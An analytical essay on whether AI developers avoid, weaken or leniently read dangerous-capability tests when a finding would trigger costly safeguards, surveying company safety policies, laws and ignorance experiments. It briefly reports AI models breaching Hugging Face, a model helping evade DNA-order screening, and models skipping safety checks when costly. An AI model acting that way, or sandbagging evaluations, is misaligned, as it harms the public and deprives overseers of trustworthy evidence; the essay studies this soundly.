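# Strategic ignorance when finding a danger would trigger costly obligations

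## How a test result can create a costly duty

An AI developer has trained a new language model and plans to sell access to it within weeks. It must first decide whether to run a test that could show that the model helps people make biological weapons. If the test finds nothing alarming, the launch goes ahead. If it shows that the model gives real help, the developer's own published safety policy, and in some places the law, may require it to build filters, tighten security, or postpone or abandon the launch. If the developer never runs the test, it has no finding to act on, and under some rules it has no such obligation.

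Strategic ignorance means not finding something out, at least partly because knowing it would bring costs or duties. Finding-triggered duties apply only once a firm has found or declared a danger. They may give firms, especially AI developers, a reason to test less, test weakly or interpret their results generously. If they do, a rule meant to protect people from dangerous products may leave the danger in place while making firms less likely to discover it.

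### What the test can and cannot find

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as help with a cyberattack or with making a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that companies and governments rely partly on such tests for highly consequential release decisions.

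Evaluators can't test the whole harm directly, because that would mean letting people build a weapon. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) is an interview with Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads the American research institute's work on AI and biotechnology. She points out that getting information from a model is one small step, because an attacker must still obtain materials, design and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Evaluators therefore rely on what she calls "snapshots" of parts of this process.

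*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio, an independent evaluator that studies biological misuse of AI, tested OpenAI's latest flagship model. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, before the model's public release on 17 November 2026. Its staff asked the model hard questions about laboratory work, set it multi-step tasks such as rebuilding a published biological AI tool, measured how often it refused hazardous requests, and had virologists question it by hand. An early version of the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with a baseline of 21.6% for PhD-level experts. The score excludes questions that the model refused, so it reflects the model's knowledge more than what a paying customer could get from it. A high score also doesn't prove that a novice could make anything with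 the model's help.

Trials with people come closer to that point. Researchers give some participants a model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets. They measure uplift, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines as the increase in an adversary's capability that the model provides beyond what other public research or tools already allow. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The same paper describes an early trial in which RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 64 of 100 such trials. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large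 effect, and it used models from summer 2023, so a developer can learn almost nothing from it about a 2026 model.

A poor result is also ambiguous because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. Testers reword the questions, give the model tools, allow it many attempts, train it further on the task, or work with a version that has no safety training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from computer security in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (errors that let an attacker write past the memory a program has set aside). A later project, Naptime, ran the same model with better scaffolding, the software and tools that testers build around a model.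 It exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

Barnett and Thiergart, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that a test can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one, because a failure may only mean that the testers stopped too soon. They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people, where testers need only be better than the likely attackers at elicitation, meaning drawing out a model's abilities. Testers may manage this if they have tools and unprotected versions of the model that attackers lack, but Barnett and Thiergart think current tests do not meet that standard. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI capabilities, supports the general point. It cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that on certain multi-step tasks the choice of elicitation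 changed the results much more than the choice of model version did. On this reading, a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about only one testing configuration.

Elicitation can therefore be more or less thorough, and the developer usually decides how thorough it is. Even an outside evaluator depends on the developer. OpenAI gave SecureBio an unreleased version of the model without biological safeguards, along with suggestions for drawing out the model's full ability. An evaluator with four days and only the public product would have learned much less, and its report might have looked more reassuring.

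### What crossing a threshold can cost

A test result matters to the business once someone compares it with a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which a policy or law calls for more safeguards. Many thresholds appear in frontier safety policies, in which AI developers state publicly which model capabilities call for which safeguards. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers tests of one of Meta's models, uses two thresholds for biology and chemistry. One concerns the spread of medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and the other concerns the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's threshold, which depends on whether a model enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. The reviewers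 gave that developer only partial credit because it set no benchmark or trial score at which the safeguards would be required.

When a threshold is stated in words, the developer has to judge whether its test scores meet it, and the evidence is often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's revised safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

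Whatever a firm must spend or forgo once a duty applies is the triggered cost. For an AI developer it takes several forms.

Filters, often called classifiers, are the most familiar safeguard. They are programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Karnofsky lists the work they required at Anthropic. Engineers had to build them into the live product, keep running costs low and update the filters as they changed. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partner companies selling the same models ran the same filters. Filters also give some customers a worse product. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models respond over time to 542 biology prompts that experts have sorted by risk. One Anthropic model answered about 37% of the benign prompts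 until early November 2026, when the share rose to about 57%. The benign group includes borderline questions, so most users would probably be refused less often than these figures suggest, but a biologist with legitimate borderline questions would be refused often.

A developer that relies on filters also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's effort centred on limiting how much data could leave its systems, and he worries that this drew attention from more basic kinds of security. Such work can be extensive. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* (2026) reports that the company was moving well over 100 people towards security, monitoring and alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human intentions), and had set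 up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights. No dangerous finding forced that move. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week postponement of its next training run proactive.

Delay may be the heaviest cost in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on two kinds of "costly delays". Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because it found that its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models required, and it had limited its own staff's use of one model while it tested further. A firm can be as reluctant to learn that its safeguards are inadequate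 as to learn that its model is dangerous. Amodei also said that Anthropic had earlier held back its model Mythos for four months for safety, as Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. He has an interest in showing that his company makes sacrifices for safety, but there is little doubt that delay hurts it commercially.

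A developer may also have to halt a release. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026) concerns a case in which OpenAI stopped the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns. Having to halt a release is worst for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Guerra's team at RAND found that stripping the safeguards from such models was trivial and cheap, and the developer cannot enforce any safeguards after publication. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's tests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, but those refusals protect the public only while users leave them in place. If the developer of an open-weight model found that it gave real help with biological weapons, it could not rely on filters,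 and the remaining remedy might be to keep the weights private and give up the planned release.

A developer has little reason to avoid finding a problem that it can fix in days. SecureBio's first round of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra showed that one version, with its outer filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them, and the model still came out four days after the final report. The incentive to stay ignorant grows with the burden that a finding would trigger. For the highest thresholds in Anthropic's old policy, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach the required protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He writes that declaring a model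 had crossed one of those thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company". He describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He also wanted the policy changed, so his account is partly advocacy.

### Three ways to avoid the finding

The developer with the new language model can respond to the prospect of such costs in three ways. It can test less, for example by running the biological test on an early version of the model and not repeating it after further training has made the model more capable. It can test weakly, for example by giving the model one attempt at each question, with no tools and with its safety training still in place. Or it can interpret the results leniently. If the model outscores virologists, the developer can conclude that the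 result crosses no threshold because answering questions is so far from making a weapon.

A developer that waits until just before launch to test a model may comply with every rule about releases and still go months without knowing whether the model is dangerous. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can do harm as soon as it exists, because someone may steal it or an employee may misuse it. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use a model widely.

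Each of these responses can also have an innocent cause. Tests take money and scarce specialists, good elicitation takes time, and a result judged borderline may really be borderline. A missing or inadequate test is therefore weak evidence of strategic ignorance. Stronger evidence would show that the firm tested less, or judged the results more leniently, than it would have if a bad result had not triggered costly obligations.

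Drug makers choose how large a safety trial to run, and polluting firms choose how carefully to measure their emissions. Both know that a bad result can bring a warning label, a lost market, a fine or an expensive repair. Regulators, courts and researchers have watched them make these choices for decades, so their record can show how firms behave under such duties while the record of AI developers is still short.

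## Which AI safety rules depend on what the developer finds

A finding-triggered duty applies only once a firm has established that a danger exists. If two developers have models that could give equal help with a biological weapon, only the one that has tested its model and declared it over a threshold has to build safeguards.

Lawmakers and companies can also tie a duty to something other than what the developer finds. A duty triggered by size applies to every model trained with more than a set amount of computing, or to every firm above a set revenue. Other duties are triggered by an act, such as releasing a model or using it internally, or by harm, after an incident. A developer cannot avoid any of these duties by not testing, although a firm must notice an incident before it can report it. A default duty goes further and applies unless the firm shows that the danger is absent. A developer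 that has not tested must then build the safeguards, which gives it a reason to test. It still has a reason to prefer tests that find no danger.

Most real rules mix these triggers. A law may apply to developers with large revenues, require them to assess each model at release, and make costly safeguards or delays depend on the results. Whether such a law rewards ignorance depends mainly on what triggers the safeguards or delays. If a finding triggers them, it also matters who makes the finding and how thoroughly they must look.

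### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first frontier safety policy from any company. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the research blog of GovAI, an AI governance institute. The policy paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the rewrite, still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

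From version 2.0 of October 2024, Anthropic's policy required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". If Anthropic could not make that case for a model, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. On paper, the duty therefore applied almost by default, rather than only when Anthropic found a danger. But Anthropic both wrote and judged the case, so it still faced the pressure Karnofsky described to declare that a model lacked the relevant ability.

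The testing requirement grew less specific over the same years. The changelog in Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the original policy set figures, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between tested models and the danger level. Version 2.0 replaced them with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. It also lengthened one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, with capability evaluations given as an example. Each change has a plausible technical reason, but together they leave outsiders with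 little to cite when arguing that a particular test was too weak.

In Version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic removed the language implying that it would pause whenever it could not keep risk acceptable. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations now include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, and a strong argument that a model which dramatically speeds up AI research is safe. Both were previously requirements. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and that the old commitment had always been conditional, because a footnote let the company lower its protections if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent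 ones.

In place of the pause, Anthropic took on duties that mostly follow a fixed schedule. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for every publicly deployed model, even if it has found no danger. For models used only inside the company, the duty usually depends on a finding, because the report must include such a model once Anthropic has "determined" that it could pose risks significantly beyond those already covered. The policy requires no such determination for models deployed internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which are always in scope.

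Anthropic already runs ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, access controls and security measures, and promises to "maintain or improve on" them. Finding that another model crosses the biological threshold, by giving real help to people with basic technical training, would therefore now add little to the company's costs.

The threshold for automated research is the most demanding. Anthropic considers it met if, among other conditions, "we observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate. In the policy's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, progress is ninefold, and double the rate would be 81-fold in a year. The word "expect" is unusual, and by including it the company gave up the option of waiting for proof. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic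 declared the threshold met in November 2026 because of what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that models from July had crossed an early warning threshold.

Crossing this line commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, and systematic checks of how its models behave. It must also get an outside review of any Risk Report that it has significantly redacted. The company had already done part of this. One of the listed measures is an internal method for breaking its own safeguards that outperforms its public bounty programme, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that goal as completed on 6 October, five weeks before the declaration. A finding adds less of a burden when the firm has already met some of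 the obligations it triggers.

An appendix to the new policy keeps a commitment to delay, which depends on what Anthropic finds about both its own models and its competitors. Anthropic will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model over the research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that its risks are contained, and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. The company concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether these conditions hold. The old policy gave it a reason not to learn too much about its own models. Under the new one, it also has no obligation to delay if it does not know enough about its competitors, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

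The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company, must approve a report when the decision to proceed relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create. Executives also propose changes to the thresholds, subject to board approval. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the research threshold would not be met if overall progress held steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. This is consistent with the threshold's purpose of catching runaway acceleration, but it shows that the company deciding whether a threshold has been met can also change the criteria for meeting it.

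### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model can be rated High, meaning it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, or Critical, meaning it could open new ones. A High rating requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A Critical rating also requires them during development, so a finding can interrupt work on an unreleased model.

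Developing or deploying a covered model triggers the duty to test it, while the required safeguards depend on the model's rating. The Decoder describes the testing as automated procedures supplemented by in-depth reviews. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and recommends a rating, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI aims for tests that approximate what a capable adversary could get the model to do. This standard is more definite than "significant effort", but OpenAI's own staff judge whether a test has met it.

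OpenAI also kept some freedom to change what a finding triggers. According to Fortune (2025), its earlier policy barred the release of anything above "medium risk". Version 2 allows the release of a High model once safeguards are in place. The company may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not rise. A finding therefore leads to negotiation over safeguards more often than it blocks a release.

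In August 2026, after its own models breached the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI does not seem to have published the finished version by early December. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, saying that the new requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", which fairly describes a rule triggered by the developer's findings.

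OpenAI's later account of its practice, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), relies more on the developer's actions to trigger safety obligations. Under it, a model must pass a safety review to advance to each stage, from research in sealed environments, through use by staff, to release. If the rewritten framework adopts this structure, a decision to move a model forward will start the inquiry, and someone will have to argue that the move is safe. The standard of proof for that argument will then matter more than the name of the level.

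The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels. Staff run early warning evaluations with an alert threshold set below each level, so that a test should flag the danger before a model reaches it. When a model reaches a level, the company must prepare a safety case, a documented argument that it has made the risk manageable, before an external launch. For the levels that concern AI research, large internal deployments can also require one. Google's own governance bodies review the case. The alert threshold helps because the company can start preparing before the most demanding obligations apply, but a developer whose tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities will be late to detect that the model has reached either the threshold or the level.

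### What "cannot rule out" changes

A dangerous-capability evaluation can clearly show that a model has the capability, clearly show that it does not, or be inconclusive. A strict finding-triggered rule requires safeguards only after a clear positive result, while a rule that applies whenever the developer *cannot rule out* the capability also requires them after an inconclusive one.

Inconclusive results are common, and Anthropic's 2025 decision to strengthen its biological safeguards rested on one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the company began strengthening its safeguards across all stages of training based on preliminary evidence that its model Astra "may meet" the Critical level for cybersecurity.

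The "cannot rule out" wording gives the developer a reason to run good tests, because a weak test cannot rule anything out and so leaves the safeguards in place. That holds only if someone refuses to accept a weak test as reassurance. If the developer decides for itself what counts as ruling out a danger, it can run a poor test, see the model fail the task, and treat that as ruling out the danger. Despite its wording, the rule is then closer to a finding trigger than to a default duty. A developer can also avoid testing altogether by deciding that the model is too similar to its predecessor to need it.

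### The European, Californian and New York laws

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then evaluate the model using protocols "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. A developer cannot avoid these obligations by leaving the model untested, because that is itself a breach.

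A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to eliciting models' abilities with state-of-the-art methods and to allowing for what realistic misusers could achieve. They must also define tiers of risk, decide whether each risk is acceptable, and proceed with development or release only if it is. This last step resembles a default duty, except that the developer makes the first judgement and the European Commission's AI Office can question it. Companies have written separate documents for these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy. A company can therefore loosen its voluntary policy without changing what it has promised regulators, so someone who reads only the voluntary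 policy may misjudge the company's obligations.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also selects developers by size. Its main duties fall on those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds, and how it applies safeguards "based on the results of assessments". The law therefore ties safeguards to what the developer finds, but it lets the developer choose the threshold, the test and the response, and sets no minimum depth of testing.

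Besides that trigger, SB 53 has others that a firm can't avoid by choosing not to look for dangers. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, including a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception would probably protect a firm that tested weakly and believed the result, but it would not protect one that ran a strong test and then described it falsely.

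As amended, New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident once they determine that one has occurred. The table sorts these rules by what triggers their costly obligations.

| Rule | What triggers the costly part | Who decides | Testing | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (2025) | Failure to show that a model is far from a threshold | Anthropic | Required, matched to likely adversaries | Stronger safeguards, or an implied pause |
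| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (2026) | For research automation, what Anthropic observes or expects; for delay, also evidence about rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Significant effort" | Security and monitoring projects; delay in narrow cases |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 (2025) | A High or Critical rating | OpenAI's leadership, on internal advice | Required for covered models | Safeguards before release, and for Critical during development |
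| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Reaching a Critical Capability Level, with an earlier alert | Google's governance bodies | Early warning evaluations | A safety case and stronger security |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Size for testing; failure to find the risk acceptable for halting | The developer, subject to the AI Office | State of the art | Mitigation, or no release |
| California's SB 53 | The company's own thresholds | The developer | Required, with no set depth | Safeguards from its own framework |
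| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | The developer | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California, with faster incident reports |

Under the company policies and the American state laws, the developer decides whether it has found a danger and also faces the obligations that such a finding triggers. The European rules come closest to separating these roles, because a regulator can challenge the developer's testing as well as its conclusion.

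### Proposals for a federal law

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October 2026 would still make intervention depend on finding a danger, but the finding would come from independent evaluators rather than the developer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), drawing on a copy obtained by Politico, reports that these evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their frontier models. An evaluator that found a sufficiently grave risk would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the department. The department would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other agency could suspend the model.

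The government could block only a model that could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure about 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as this did not affect the evaluators' independence. A developer could not avoid a finding by declining to test, but it could still influence one through the access it gave and its choice of evaluator. How much influence it had would depend largely on how strictly the department policed both.

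On 30 November Amodei proposed a broader outline. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies. There might also be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. This wait would apply whatever the tests showed, so it would be an act-triggered duty that a developer could not shorten by learning less. Mandatory safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further would work more like a default duty.

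Federal AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill, but Stanton (2026) says in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may be unenthusiastic.

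## Not knowing, refusing to know and hiding

A developer may have found no danger for several reasons. The reason determines whether a rule triggered by finding a danger discouraged the testing, and whether a court would excuse the developer if something went wrong.

Four imaginary developers are each about to release a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. The unworried developer skips the biological test because its staff think there is about a 1% chance that the model gives real help. The avoiding developer puts the chance at 30% and skips the test because a bad result would oblige it to build filters and delay the launch. The concealing developer runs a thorough test, learns that the model gives real help, and hides the result. The mistaken developer runs a weak test that its staff sincerely think is adequate, and releases the model when the test finds nothing.

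Only the avoiding developer is strategically ignorant, because it lacks knowledge it could have obtained and the duties are part of the reason. The motive is the hardest part to establish. One way to check it is to ask what each developer would do if the duties disappeared but the price of the test stayed the same. The avoiding developer would run the test, the unworried developer would still skip it, and the mistaken developer would still run its weak one.

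The unworried developer skips the test to save the cost of running it. It expects to learn almost nothing, so it may prefer to spend the money and its virologists' time elsewhere. That may be a bad decision, since even a 1% chance of helping someone make a biological weapon could justify a test, but it isn't a strategic one. The avoiding developer skips the test to escape the costly obligations it would face only if it knew of a danger. A real firm can have both motives, skipping a test because its virologists are busy and because its executives dread the result. It is strategically ignorant if the dread tipped the decision, but not if the expense alone would have stopped the test, even if the executives were relieved.

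A developer that hides a dangerous test result isn't ignorant. Under a rule that requires safeguards once a danger is found, it owes those safeguards from the moment it accepts what its test shows, so it breaks the rule by hiding the result. A developer that avoids running the test can comply with the letter of the same rule. It also has less to fear from a leak, because it has no result that an employee could take to a journalist.

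Self-deception is harder to classify. A firm that deceives itself has the evidence but talks itself out of the conclusion it supports. If the avoiding developer's staff had good reason to say 30% and gradually persuaded themselves that the figure was 1%, they would sincerely say they were unworried. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, distinguishes avoiding facts about the effects of one's actions from adopting a convenient belief about which norm applies. An AI developer does something like the first when it declines to test a model, and something like the second when it decides that an alarming score falls short of its threshold.

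Spiekermann describes an experiment by Konow that seems to show people adopting a convenient norm. Pairs of participants stuffed the same number of envelopes, but one of each pair earned more per envelope for no good reason. That person then divided the pair's joint earnings and kept 59% on average. Konow next asked the same people to divide money between two strangers in the same position, with nothing to gain themselves. After he excluded people whose choices did not fit his theory, 39% still favoured the stranger with the higher rate. A control group who had never divided money for themselves split it equally. Some participants had apparently come to believe in the rule that had benefited them, although Spiekermann says they may simply have sided with the stranger who resembled them.

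Sincere error is the hardest to tell apart from strategic ignorance, because one developer could choose a weak test by mistake and another could choose the same test because it is weak. The way a developer tests for abilities it hopes to advertise would reveal more than the test result. If its engineers give a model many attempts and good tools on coding problems but a single attempt without tools on biology, incompetence is a poor explanation.

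### Laboratory evidence that people avoid knowing

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang studied this kind of avoidance with a simple game. One player, the dictator, chose between two ways of paying themselves and an anonymous partner. Option A gave the dictator $6 and the partner $1. Option B gave each of them $5. When dictators could see all the amounts, 74% chose option B, giving up $1 so that the partner would get $4 more.

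In another version, the dictators saw only their own payments. They knew there was an even chance that the partner's payments were swapped, in which case option A would be better for both players. They could find out by clicking a button, at no charge. Spiekermann reports that 44% did not click, and that 86% of those took the $6. In the games where the players' interests did conflict, the share who chose the fair option fell from 74% to 37%.

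A dictator who cared only about how the money was divided would always click, because the information was free and could only improve the choice. Many dictators in the open game therefore seem to have chosen fairly only because they couldn't avoid knowing that the alternative was unfair. Drawing on his work with Weiss, Spiekermann suggests more charitably that some people may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain that the other person would otherwise lose. For them, the duty to share works much like a finding-triggered duty, and they haven't broken it if they don't know.

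People might also have failed to click out of laziness or because they wanted to finish sooner. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed those explanations by making dictators open one of two folders, labelled to reveal or not to reveal the partner's payments. Opening either one took the same effort, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Of the dictators, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and all of these took the $6. The study had only 54 students, half of them dictators, but its results closely matched the original.

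The effect is smaller but still clear across many experiments. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of this game. They found that 40% of participants avoided easily obtainable information about how their choice would affect someone else, and that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points compared with when participants had the information. Two members of the team give the underlying shares in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, with 55% of players choosing the altruistic option when they could see the consequences and 39% when they could avoid seeing them.

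It is less clear why people avoid the information. Vu and her colleagues found that players who asked for it were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than players who received it without asking. This gap should not exist if players failed to click only through confusion or laziness. But people who don't care about their partner also have no reason to click, so the gap can't by itself separate people looking for an excuse from people who are indifferent. The overall fall in generosity is better evidence of excuse-seeking, because indifferent people would have been selfish in either version of the game.

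Even that fall has other possible explanations. tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, point out that once a player has stayed ignorant, for whatever reason, the higher payment is the only sensible choice. A player who was merely inattentive would therefore look selfish. To separate the motives, they had the same people make three kinds of choice:

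- between money for themselves and money for a charity;
- between two charities, where one option was fairer and the other gave more in total;
- between two charities, where one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other.

In each case, participants could leave part of the information hidden. People who stayed ignorant only when their own money was at stake were plausibly looking for an excuse. Those who also stayed ignorant when choosing between a fair and an efficient split may have disliked hard choices, and those who stayed ignorant every time were probably not paying attention.

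When their own money was at stake, 22.5% of participants stayed ignorant. The researchers attributed 41% of these choices to people looking for an excuse, 33% to inattention and 19% to people avoiding a hard choice. Of the supposed excuse-seekers, 52% had been generous when they could see everything, while 43% had been selfish both times and so gained nothing from the excuse. On these figures, only about a fifth of the choices to stay ignorant clearly fit the standard account, in which people would have been generous had they known the consequences. Rates of ignorance vary widely between experiments. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, about two-thirds of participants avoided learning how their choice would affect their partner.

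The experiments show that some people will turn down free information that might oblige them to give up as little as a dollar, even when nobody can identify them. They don't show how many firms would do the same. A player could learn the truth immediately with a click, but a dangerous-capability evaluation is expensive and may be inconclusive, so a developer has more innocent reasons to skip it. Developers also have to worry about regulators, lawsuits and their own employees, which the players did not.

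Other differences make avoidance more likely in firms. The developer could save far more than a dollar, and an ordinary profit calculation could lead its executives to avoid looking even if they had no need to protect their self-image. The players could still be selfish once they knew, and many were, whereas a developer that finds a danger may have a written obligation to act. Spiekermann adds that people find it easier to keep a convenient belief when their peers share it, though the experiments he reviews mostly concern individuals.

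AI models have so far shown little sign of the same motive. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) gave four models the option of checking safety evidence before a simulated launch. None justified skipping the check by a wish not to know, though a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. They mostly skipped it when it was costly or threatened the reward for launching. Only OpenAI's o3 often seemed deterred from checking by the duty to fix problems.

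### How courts treat ignorance

A firm's ignorance does not always protect it in court. Actual knowledge means that the firm was aware of the fact, and of the four developers only the concealing one has it. Its test result and any staff messages about it could prove that knowledge if they came out.

Courts can also treat a defendant as though it knew a fact if it was wilfully blind, meaning that it believed the fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The leading American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, wanted to supply deep fryers to an American company. It bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer had no American patent markings because Pentalpha bought it in Hong Kong. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check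 for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design. He missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that the product infringed none of the patents he had found.

SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, which the Court held to require knowledge that the acts were infringing. Pentalpha replied that it had not known of the patent until SEB sued its customer. The Court decided that wilful blindness could satisfy the knowledge requirement if the defendant subjectively believed that there was a high probability that the fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Eight of the nine justices agreed that a jury could find that Pentalpha had met both conditions. Its chief executive held American patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack American markings. The Court could see no reason for withholding information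 from the lawyer except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

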